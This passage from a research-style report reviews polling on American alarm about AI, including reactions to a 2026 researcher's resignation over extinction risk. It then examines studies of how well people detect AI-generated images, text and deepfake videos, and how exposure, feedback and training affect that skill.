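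Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI. In the relationships pair, one group read about chatbots as romantic partners and the other about the brain chemistry of love. A reader might distrust the idea of dating a chatbot but accept a finding about oxytocin, whether a person or an AI had discovered it. The medical excerpts were better matched, with one about an algorithm that detects cervical cancer and the other about a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the gap between them was by far the smallest.

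Nikolova and Angrisani also found that people who already followed AI closely didn't react differently, which is another sign that knowing more about AI doesn't remove the mistrust. But only 49 of the 744 people in the AI group rated their awareness of AI in the top two of five levels, so the experiment included few people who knew AI well. It was also run only once, so it can't show whether trust grows or shrinks with time.

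### Alarm without urgency

People can be alarmed by AI without thinking about it much or doing anything about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) collects figures that show how large the gap between alarm and thought or action can be, though some of the comparisons are weaker than they look.

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

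Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, which SmarterArticles cites as evidence of how salient AI is, doesn't measure worry about AI. Gallup read out a list of sixteen subjects, and AI wasn't one of them. The survey does show that 61% of Americans worried a great deal about healthcare.

AP-NORC's question about the government's priorities wasn't open-ended either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can easily agree that something is important, and they can say the same about many other things.

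Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, featured prominently in major races before the November midterm elections. This suggests that voters have begun to think about this part of AI, since candidates don't usually campaign on issues that voters ignore.

Willingness to act is lower still, at least judging by street protests. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles compares this turnout with the American polls, which is a bit unfair because Londoners aren't a sample of Americans and marching is only one way to act.

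Continuing to use chatbots is not good evidence that someone's alarm is insincere either. A person who thinks AI may destroy humanity would not reduce that risk by drafting her emails by hand. It would make more sense for her to support a law that binds everyone, and such support is much more common than giving up chatbots. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it.

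### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

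The resignation was unusual for the reply it drew from inside the company. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

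According to SmarterArticles, the Guardian weighed the warnings on 9 September, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell alongside sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real problems. On 12 September Vox ran a piece headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately slowing AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei. Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened". President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, blamed "very negative forces", and soon began calling the fears a hoax.

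The episode resembles Downs's alarmed discovery of a problem that experts already knew about. It differs from most of the releases in this report because Coxon and Hubinger told people what insiders believed about future capabilities, rather than revealing a new one.

Within days, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico, from 13 to 15 September, and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI someday destroying humanity. That total included 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. SmarterArticles treats the result as proof that the week had moved public opinion, presumably by comparison with YouGov's 53% the previous October. But YouGov had asked whether destruction was *likely*, and a person can see a moderate risk of something she thinks unlikely. Without the "moderate" answers, the Politico figure is 37%, which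 could be misread as a fall.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. But both polls were taken during the news coverage, when alarm would be highest if it were going to fade.

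In an AP-NORC poll conducted from 24 to 28 September, after two weeks of headlines about extinction, 64% said AI was developing too fast. That was only a point above Pew's 63% in February and well below YouGov's 71% in May. Six weeks after the resignation, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) still found that majorities saw risks in AI and fewer people saw benefits. The simplest reading is that the episode drew enormous attention but added only modestly, if at all, to the number of people uneasy about AI.

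It may have done more to deepen their unease, which a question about pace can't measure. Someone who thought in May that AI was moving too fast, and was losing sleep over it in September, would have given the same answer both times. Pew's question about whether people are concerned or excited would be the best check, but Pew last asked it in June, about ten weeks before Coxon resigned. The count of 104 million views covers a single day, so it can't show how quickly attention faded.

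### Why alarm may grow with use

No single cause explains all three trends in Americans' alarm about AI: the jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the plateau since, and the recent rise among young adults.

The evidence gives little support to the idea that people are alarmed because AI has harmed them personally. Most chatbot users find chatbots helpful, and Dutch people's opinion of ChatGPT didn't worsen as they got to know it. But good experiences can also alarm people. A junior copywriter who sees a chatbot produce a decent brochure in ten seconds learns that it's useful and that her employer may not need her. Her opinion of the chatbot and her fear of its consequences would then rise together, and the more she used it, the more reason she would have for both.

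Fear for jobs therefore has the best support. It grew quickest among the under-30s, who have used ChatGPT the longest, and seven in ten Americans in Quinnipiac University's poll expected AI to cut jobs. The fear extends beyond office workers. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running on the highway day and night. But the evidence linking use to fear is still only that the longest use and the fastest-growing fear occurred in the same age group. Nobody has shown that young people who use AI more became more worried about work than those who use it less.

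Concern about data centres came too late to explain the 2023 jump in alarm, but it may be helping to keep alarm high now. About two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the October poll, and a larger share opposed building them nearby. Cost seems to be a large part of the reason, and getting used to chatbots doesn't lower electricity bills. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. More people named electricity costs as their biggest concern (29%) than job losses (21%).

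Distrust of AI companies could also sustain alarm, since dread, in Slovic's sense, depends partly on whether anyone seems to be in control. The polls contain more evidence of distrust of politicians than of companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. On the companies, Politico found that only about half of adults thought the AI leaders who issued warnings in September believed what they said.

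Views of AI seem to have become more partisan very recently. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. The questions were worded slightly differently, but it is hard to see why that would affect Republicans so much more than Democrats. Trump dismissed the extinction warnings between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed his lead.

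## People's ability to spot AI-made content as generators change

People can grow used to AI, or more afraid of it, without getting better at recognising what it makes. Their score on a real-or-fake test depends on both their detection skill and how readily they answer "fake".

### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates skill at spotting fakes from a general tendency to call things fake. It does this by comparing the hit rate, which is the share of fakes that people call fake, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real items that they wrongly call fake.

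The theory assumes that every item gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of being fake. The impressions from real items form a bell curve, and those from fakes form a second bell curve further up the scale. The viewer chooses a cut-off and answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. Skill is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, which psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"):

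d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of 0 means people are guessing. Response bias, written c, measures where people put the cut-off between "real" and "AI-made". It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, so a positive c means people lean towards answering "real" and a negative c means they lean towards "AI-made".

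Suppose a public catches half of all fakes and wrongly flags a fifth of real items. After a few years of headlines about deepfakes, it has become more suspicious:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 50% | 80% |
| Real items wrongly flagged | 20% | 50% |
| d′ | 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Accuracy when half the items are fake | 65% | 65% |

The public now catches many more fakes, but only because people have become more willing to call any item fake, including real ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, so a news report that detection of fakes had risen from 50% to 80% would be true but very misleading.

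Accuracy stays at 65% only because half the items are fake. If only 50 items in a feed of 1,000 are fake, the public at first catches 25 of them and wrongly flags 190 real items, for an accuracy of 78.5%. Once people are more suspicious, they catch 40 fakes but wrongly flag 475 real items, and accuracy drops to 51.5%.

### Results from 2021 to 2024

In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) applied this theory to deepfakes, videos in which AI has altered or replaced someone's face. They showed 210 people 16 clips of strangers, each about ten seconds long, and told them that half were deepfakes. Participants were right 57.6% of the time, with a d′ of 0.48. They answered "authentic" for 67.4% of the clips, which means they caught about 40% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged about 25% of the real clips. Fourteen people answered "authentic" every time.

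Their bias towards answering "real" (c = 0.52) barely reduced their accuracy. An unbiased person with the same skill would have been right 59.6% of the time, so the main problem was that they had trouble telling real clips from deepfakes. They overestimated their ability to do so, with average confidence in each answer between 74% and 83%. But the clips came from a set of 3,000 that were especially difficult for detection software, and people might have done better on ordinary deepfakes.

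Groh and colleagues ran a much larger test of deepfake videos, with 15,016 participants. They report in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) that people were about as accurate as the leading detection software but made different mistakes.

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people judged whether faces in still images were real or synthetic. The images came from a set of 400 synthetic faces and 400 matching real ones. Participants were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate experiment, people rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

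Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* that a 2024 meta-analysis covered 56 studies of audio, images, text and video. They found only nine studies that measured how accurately people judge photorealistic fake faces, and in most of these, untrained people did little better than chance.

Results for video were more varied. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. In one of those studies, people recognised 71% of the deepfakes classed as easy and only 25% of those classed as very difficult. Even then, a single figure for how well people detect deepfakes meant little, because it depended so much on which deepfakes the researchers had picked.

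### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

The most recent review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), covers a newer generation of AI through 30 studies, published in 2025 and early 2026, in which people judged text, images or voices. Average accuracy ranged from 28% for language instructors trying to recognise machine translations into Arabic to 100% for two expert poets. Some studies tested people in more than one setting, so Ramos compared 34 estimates with chance. Eight were clearly above 50%, one was clearly below, and the other 25 could not be distinguished from guessing.

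Those 25 results are weaker evidence of guessing than they seem, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of people in each study and ignored how many items each person judged. In one study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The review counts their result as compatible with chance because there were only two of them. Someone who gets 97 out of 100 statements right is not guessing, although two such people can't show how well other raters would do.

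The small sample matters more for the poets. Both correctly identified the AI-generated poem, but two people guessing by coin flip would both be right a quarter of the time.

Ramos used this method because most of the studies published only pooled results. Treating every answer as independent would also be wrong, because one unusually good judge can supply many of the right ones. The true margins lie somewhere between those the two approaches give. Many of the smaller studies are therefore inconclusive, and the review can't show that the people in them had no skill.

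The average also hides a difference between kinds of content:

| | Estimates | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

Most of the review's evidence that people are guessing therefore comes from studies of text, though some of these found a little skill. In one, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.53, similar to that of participants who watched deepfakes in Köbis and colleagues' study.

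### A portrait test with high scores

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found a very different result in an online test that ran from August 2025 to January 2026. Each of the 1,664 participants, aged 20 to 69, judged 20 portraits: ten real photographs, five images from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. They averaged 85.2% correct, and half scored 90% or more.

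Kim and Kim gave each generator a real portrait, asked it to write a prompt that would recreate the picture, and had it generate a fake from that prompt. The fakes therefore had roughly the same subjects as the real photographs. Participants saw the right answers for four practice portraits but not during the test.

Accuracy fell with age. Among people using phones, it dropped by 0.607 percentage points per year of age, so a 65-year-old would typically score about 24 points lower than a 25-year-old. Among people using computers, it dropped by 0.230 points per year, or about 9 points over the same forty years. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points below men, but computer users showed no such gap. Few older people took the test on a computer, so the estimates for computer users are uncertain.

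Kim and Kim caution that the difference between scores of 48% in 2022 and 85% in 2025 may not mean people got better at spotting AI images, because they tested people only once and on only two generators. Their results might reflect what people had learned from seeing such images, but might equally reflect the choice of portraits.

### Why the results conflict

A test from about the same time contrasts most sharply with theirs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) also asked volunteers to judge 20 images online, and the 165 participants were right only 54% of the time.

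Self-selection may have raised the scores in both studies, but it can't account for the 31-point gap between them. Kim and Kim, whose participants scored high on portraits, recruited through online communities and social media and rewarded people with a score report and a playful title, which probably attracted people who enjoy such puzzles. Pavão's volunteers also came through social media and personal contacts, and Pavão thinks they knew more about AI than most people do.

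The choice of images probably explains more. Pavão ran each prompt several times in Midjourney v7, an image generator, and kept the most realistic results because many of the others still looked artificial. Pavão reasonably argues that people who post AI portraits online also choose the best ones. The 54% therefore applies to carefully chosen fakes rather than everything Midjourney produces.

The choice of real photographs also matters. Kim and Kim took theirs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, while Pavão used pictures of men and women from a broader set of web images. Pavão's participants wrongly judged 44% of the real photographs to be AI-made, compared with about 15% among Kim and Kim's phone users. Perhaps the web images looked more staged, or very convincing fakes made people doubt the real photographs too.

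In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef tested 136 people on the kinds of photographs that customers send in with complaints and insurance claims, such as spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. They made one fake from each prompt with each of six generators and did not pick out the best. They kept the pictures small and prevented people from zooming in.

| | Material | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged | d′ |
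|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | deepfake videos | 40% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Pavão | hand-picked images of people | 52% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues | photographs used as evidence | 65% | 36% | 0.76 |
| Kim and Kim, phone users | portraits | 84% | 15% | 2.0 |

The last three d′ values are approximate because they come from average rates, but the differences between rows are far too large to be rounding errors.

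Tan and colleagues' participants were roughly unbiased overall, but they were much more suspicious of some kinds of picture than others. They wrongly flagged 51% of real receipts as AI-made, but only 27.5% of real photographs of defective products. Even within one experiment, changing the mix of pictures could make the public look more suspicious.

Participants' age could affect their scores more than the device they use. A sample with many people in their twenties will do much better than one with the age mix of the whole adult population. In the portrait test, people on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, and some of that difference may be due to who uses which device.

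People can be much better at spotting AI when they are warned beforehand. Ramos describes an experiment in which 21 women had typed conversations, some with a human experimenter and some with an AI. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports a similar contrast for video, with 51% accuracy among people who had not been told to look for deepfakes and 66% among forewarned people in earlier research. The second comparison is looser because its figures come from different studies.

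A warning might make people look more carefully, or it might only make them more suspicious. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that people who see a warning label on a video can't simply look closer and find the faults for themselves. Warnings don't explain why the portrait and Midjourney tests disagree, because both told people that some of the images were AI-made. But the warnings do suggest that both scores overstate how often someone scrolling through a feed, with no reason to be suspicious, would notice a fake.

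High scores on strangers' faces may not carry over to the faces of people we know, either. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in the title of their paper, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, at about the time that Kim and Kim's volunteers were scoring 85%.

### Newer generators are not always harder

The year each study's images were made might explain the conflict if each new generator were harder to detect than the last. Guo and colleagues tested that idea by randomly assigning 524 people to one of five generators. Before any training, each person judged ten faces one at a time and, in ten other questions, picked the real face from a pair. The table gives the average accuracy for everyone who saw each generator's images.

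| Generator | Year | One face at a time | Real and fake side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

Faces from the oldest generator were the hardest to detect, and each of the next three generators was easier to detect than the one before. GPT-5's faces were harder to detect than Stable Diffusion's, but still much easier than StyleGAN2's. These figures are fairly rough. Two groups of just under 50 people saw GPT-5's faces, and their results differed by 7 points before training, even though both groups had done exactly the same thing.

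Guo and colleagues explain the order by the kinds of mistakes each generator makes. Faces from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often look too polished, which people notice at a glance. StyleGAN2's mistakes are usually small and local, such as earrings that don't match or hair that runs into the skin, and people have to know where to look.

The real photographs may also have favoured the older generators. Guo and colleagues, like Kim and Kim, took them from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN2's standard face model. StyleGAN2 had therefore learned to imitate the framing and amateur lighting of the real photographs in the test. GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion worked from written descriptions, and people may have noticed that the resulting pictures did not look like Flickr snapshots. That would help them much less on a website full of professional portraits. Nobody has tested this explanation,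 but it fits participants' poor results at spotting Pavão's Midjourney images, which they had to tell from a more varied set of real ones.

Detection rates can also vary widely between generators of the same age. Tan and colleagues tested six generators that all ranked among the best available at the time. People recognised 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, 83% from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, 62% from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, 53% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. In the portrait test, phone users recognised 88% of Imagen 3's faces and 80% of ChatGPT-4o's. In one study in Ramos's review, people recognised 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

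Participants in a study by Tan and colleagues were noticeably more likely to flag a picture from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as AI-made than a real photograph. They flagged close to 50% of that generator's pictures and 36% of the real ones. Tan and colleagues call the results for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%, but that is the right benchmark for guessing only if people also flag half of the real photographs. The d′ for Gemini-3-Pro-Image is about 0.3, where 0 means people can't tell the pictures from real ones at all, compared with about 1.8 for Qwen-Image-Plus.

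A generator's release date is therefore a poor guide to how well it will fool people. Its training goals, the real content it is compared with, and whether someone has picked out its best results matter more. Generators still seem to be improving, though, since the best of Tan and colleagues' six came close to defeating participants' attempts to identify its output, even without any selection.

### Whether skill has changed over time

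The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI-made content has become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025. It cites a study in which people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for a human's 77% of the time, and another in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The claim is plausible, and the report also shows images made from one prompt between 2022 and 2025 that become visibly more realistic. But each study measured people at only one time, so neither shows a change. The 77% and 80% are also rates of missed fakes. Calculating d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, also requires knowing how often the same people recognised a real human or a real recording.

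Two studies of StyleGAN2 faces allow a crude comparison over time. Nightingale and Farid's participants were right about the faces 48% of the time in a 2022 paper, and Guo and colleagues' untrained participants were right 57% of the time in a 2026 paper. People may have improved, but the two teams used different participants and different images, and the choice of faces alone could easily produce a gap that size. Other early studies of fake faces, cited by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, had already found accuracy of 60% to 65%.

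The closest thing to a continuous record comes from Reddit. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a forum where people post pictures and videos and others debate whether they are AI-made. When a poster already knows the answer and is testing the forum, a program summarises the comments after 12 hours as a score between "real" and "AI" before revealing the answer. Elmas had the score and the answer for 285 posts made since May 2025.

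The forum as a whole was right 72.3% of the time. It caught 95 of the 119 AI-made items and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Over the year, its members became more suspicious of both real and AI-made items. The odds of wrongly flagging a real item rose by about 16% a month, and the odds of catching an AI-made one rose by about 14% a month, though the second trend narrowly missed statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out. Elmas describes accuracy as declining in the introduction, but the change in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

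This is close to the imaginary public that went from catching 50% of fakes to 80% with no gain in skill. It also contrasts with the strong lean towards "real" that Köbis and colleagues found in 2021. But that lean was for video clips, and the forum attracts people who are already suspicious. Someone who wants to fool the forum with a real photograph will also choose one that looks fake, so the forum's false-alarm rate is probably higher than in everyday life.

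The forum's record can't show whether its members' skill changed, because the pictures changed every month. Steady accuracy could mean that members improved as the fakes became more convincing, or that they got worse as posters chose easier pictures.

To separate changes in people from changes in generators, researchers would need to repeat a test with two sets of items. One set would stay fixed, and the other would consist of new fakes and new real items, chosen by the same rule each time. Suppose the d′ values came out like this:

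| | Tested in year 1 | Tested in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Items from year 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Items from year 3 | not yet made | 0.6 |

People now score 0.4 higher on the old fakes than they used to, but they score 0.8 lower on the new fakes than on the old ones. A researcher who tested only current items would see a drop from 1.0 to 0.6 and might conclude that people had lost skill. Testing only the old items would show an improvement but would not reveal that people were being fooled more often.

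Each round should use new participants, since people who have taken the test before may remember the items or improve with practice. They should come from the same kind of source, with the same mix of ages and devices, and receive the same warning. Researchers would also have to report hits and false alarms separately, which many existing studies don't do.

Nobody appears to have repeatedly tested people on both a fixed set of images and the newest fakes. Kim and Kim say that repeated data of this kind are missing. Guo and colleagues retested their participants after five months, but had trained them all in between. Pavão has published all 120 images with their labels, and Tan and colleagues plan to release their 1,400, so the fixed set already exists. Results for the newest fakes have to be collected at the time, because how well people in 2026 could spot that year's fakes can't be measured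 in 2028.

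## What exposure, feedback and training do to the ability to spot fakes

Someone who scrolls past a hundred AI-generated pictures a week and never learns which ones they were gets exposure but no feedback. An online quiz that shows the right answer after each guess gives feedback. Training is deliberate instruction, such as a video that teaches viewers to check for mismatched earrings. As AI becomes routine, most people will get far more exposure than feedback or training.

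### Exposure without answers

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, showed 271 people 20 silent five-second clips each and asked whether a camera or a computer had made them. People with more experience of AI tools made significantly fewer mistakes about the fake clips (p = 0.0137). But the groups were very uneven in size. Only 3.4% of participants, about nine people, had never heard of tools like ChatGPT, while 73.4% had used at least one.

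Someone who had once asked ChatGPT for a recipe counted as highly experienced, even if she had never seen a deepfake. The measure may therefore reflect age or interest in technology more than practice. The breakdown by experience also covers only mistakes about fake clips, so someone who called every clip fake would have looked skilled. Seven of the eight kinds of clip were fake, which would also have favored suspicious viewers.

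Exposure may teach people little because they rarely learn that a fake has fooled them. Pavão suggests that people remember the fakes they caught and don't notice the ones that fooled them. For example, someone who spots a six-fingered hand remembers catching that fake, but still believes that the convincing one he saw a minute earlier was a real photograph.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether people improve without being told the answers. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after each pair, while the rest got their results only at the end. People without feedback were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve over the 17 pairs. Those who felt surest of an answer were right less than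 half the time. How often people used AI in daily life did not predict accuracy in either group.

### Frequent users who spot AI text

The best evidence that experience helps also comes from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half by journalists and half by AI models, judge which were which, and explain each judgment in a paragraph. The first five people read 60 articles. Four of them rarely or never used AI for writing, and they did about as well as chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, who did similarly well.

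| | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five frequent users | 92.7% | 4.0% |
| Four others | 56.7% | 51.7% |

The frequent users' d′ works out to about 3.2, well above the 2.0 in the portrait test, while the others' is about 0.1. Across five experiments, the frequent users' majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles. Russell and colleagues never told the frequent users which of their verdicts were right.

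It is less clear whether using ChatGPT made these people skilled or whether people who are already good at judging prose end up editing AI text. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the four recruits were chosen by background and could easily have done badly. But people who edit for a living probably already read more closely than others. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to write with ChatGPT for several months and test them before and after.

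The frequent users' explanations suggest that at least part of their skill came from experience, since being a good judge of prose wouldn't tell anyone which words GPT-4o overuses. They knew that AI overused particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The other four thought the opposite about grammar, and they took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

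This seems to conflict with the Czech result, but Milička and colleagues asked how often people worked with AI at all, while Russell and colleagues asked whether people used it for writing. The Czech participants also saw only about a hundred words of each text, and Russell's readers saw whole articles. Feedback may matter more than either difference. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft and then edits it knows which sentences the AI wrote, but someone reading anonymous posts in a feed isn't told.

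Knowing a subject well doesn't make up for a lack of familiarity with AI text. Ramos describes one study in which experienced running coaches often couldn't tell an AI-made half-marathon plan from an expert's, and another in which spine surgeons couldn't tell who had written applicants' personal statements.

### Feedback on texts and videos

In the Czech experiment, participants who saw the correct answer after each pair of texts chose correctly 65.1% of the time, almost ten points more often than those who didn't. Their odds of choosing correctly rose by about 5% with each pair. They can't have improved by remembering texts, because the texts were new each time, or just by becoming more suspicious, because every pair contained exactly one AI text and they had to choose between the two.

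Feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting false beliefs. Participants in both groups tended to assume that the more readable text was human, although they found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time. Those who got feedback relied on this assumption less. All the AI texts came from one version of GPT-4o, so these participants may have learned that model's habits rather than those of AI writing in general.

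In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback affects people's ability to spot deepfake videos with sound. They had 110 people judge 40 clips, half of them fake, from a research collection called FakeAVCeleb, and showed them the right answer after each judgement. Participants then judged the same clips again in a new order. Afterwards they did both rounds with 40 clips from another collection, the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC).

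| | FakeAVCeleb, first round | FakeAVCeleb, second round | DFDC, first round | DFDC, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.3% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Fakes missed | 49.0% | 38.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% |
| Real clips wrongly flagged | 24.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.1% |

People missed significantly fewer fakes in the second round, but their false alarms did not change significantly. Hashmi and colleagues say their figures can't separate better skill from a greater readiness to answer "fake", but the two error rates together allow a rough check. If people had only become more suspicious, catching as many fakes as they did in the second FakeAVCeleb round would have raised their false alarms to about 33%. False alarms stayed at 25%, so people did get better at telling real from fake among these particular clips.

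Participants may have improved just by remembering some of the answers. Someone who remembered the answer to one FakeAVCeleb clip in eight, and judged the rest as before, would have improved by the full 4.7 points. For DFDC, remembering about one in five would have been enough to account for the improvement. The researchers didn't test people on clips they had never seen, and had no comparison group that watched everything twice without feedback.

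The skill didn't seem to carry over. After two rounds of feedback on FakeAVCeleb, people scored 59.5% when they began the DFDC clips, lower than their very first score. The DFDC clips vary more in lighting, pose and quality, so they may just be harder, but the earlier practice gave no visible advantage.

Participants also reversed 27.6% of their answers on FakeAVCeleb and 32.9% on DFDC between rounds. Most reversals corrected mistakes, but people abandoned 18% of their correct FakeAVCeleb answers and 20% of their correct DFDC answers, even though they had seen on screen that those answers were right. Their average confidence was 12 to 13 points higher than their accuracy.

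### What lessons add

People can learn the signs of a fake from a lesson instead of discovering them on their own. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read tips about common errors in AI images, a second saw the same tips with example pictures, and a third played a timed game of finding the errors. A fourth practised on ten images and saw the right answer after each one, and a fifth read a paragraph about how image generators work. A control group had no lesson.

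The lessons raised people's ability to recognise fakes by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real images, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the gain.

Guo and colleagues compared general lessons with lessons about a single generator. Each of the 524 participants took one of two courses, then judged new faces in a test covering one of five generators. The general course was a five-minute video and ten practice questions about the errors of all five generators. The specific course was a one-to-three-minute video and five questions about the generator in that person's test. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people saw one face at a time.

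| Generator | General lesson | Specific lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 |

The specific lesson was shorter but worked better for every generator except StyleGAN2. Its advantage is clearest for Stable Diffusion and GPT-5, and for the three older generators it could be due to chance. Every participant had a lesson, so some of the gains may come from practice with the test, but practice can't explain why one lesson worked better than the other.

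Five months later, 342 of the participants retook the test without seeing the lessons again. Guo and colleagues compared their new scores with their scores from just after the lesson, separately for each generator, lesson and test format. None of the 20 comparisons showed a significant loss, and the average changes ranged from a drop of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4.

These results are encouraging, but each comparison included only about 34 people, so the study could easily have missed a loss of several points. A third of the participants did not return, and those who did may have been more interested. The test also reused the images from five months earlier, but memory for particular faces probably doesn't explain the scores, because people did about as well on 20 additional judgements of new images.

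### Why learned cues expire

Guo and colleagues retested everyone on the generator they had studied. In everyday life, generators change, and the mistakes they make change with them. The researchers examined 100 faces from each generator and recorded how often each error appeared:

| Error | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 20–50% | none | none |
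| Unnatural skin patterns | over 50% | over 50% | none |
| Glasses that differ left and right, among faces with glasses | over 50% | none | none |
| Overly perfect look | none | over 50% | over 50% |

StyleGAN3 often leaves tiny oval or diamond shapes in the skin, which people can see clearly only when they enlarge the picture. People who learned to look for such faults improved by 22.8 points at picking the real face from a pair. But looking for them doesn't help with GPT-5's pictures, and it could even do harm if someone zooms in, finds ordinary skin and concludes that a fake is real.

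The general lesson hardly helped with GPT-5, probably because much of it concerned errors that GPT-5 doesn't make. The lesson specific to GPT-5 will probably become outdated too, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether it helps people recognise pictures from other generators.

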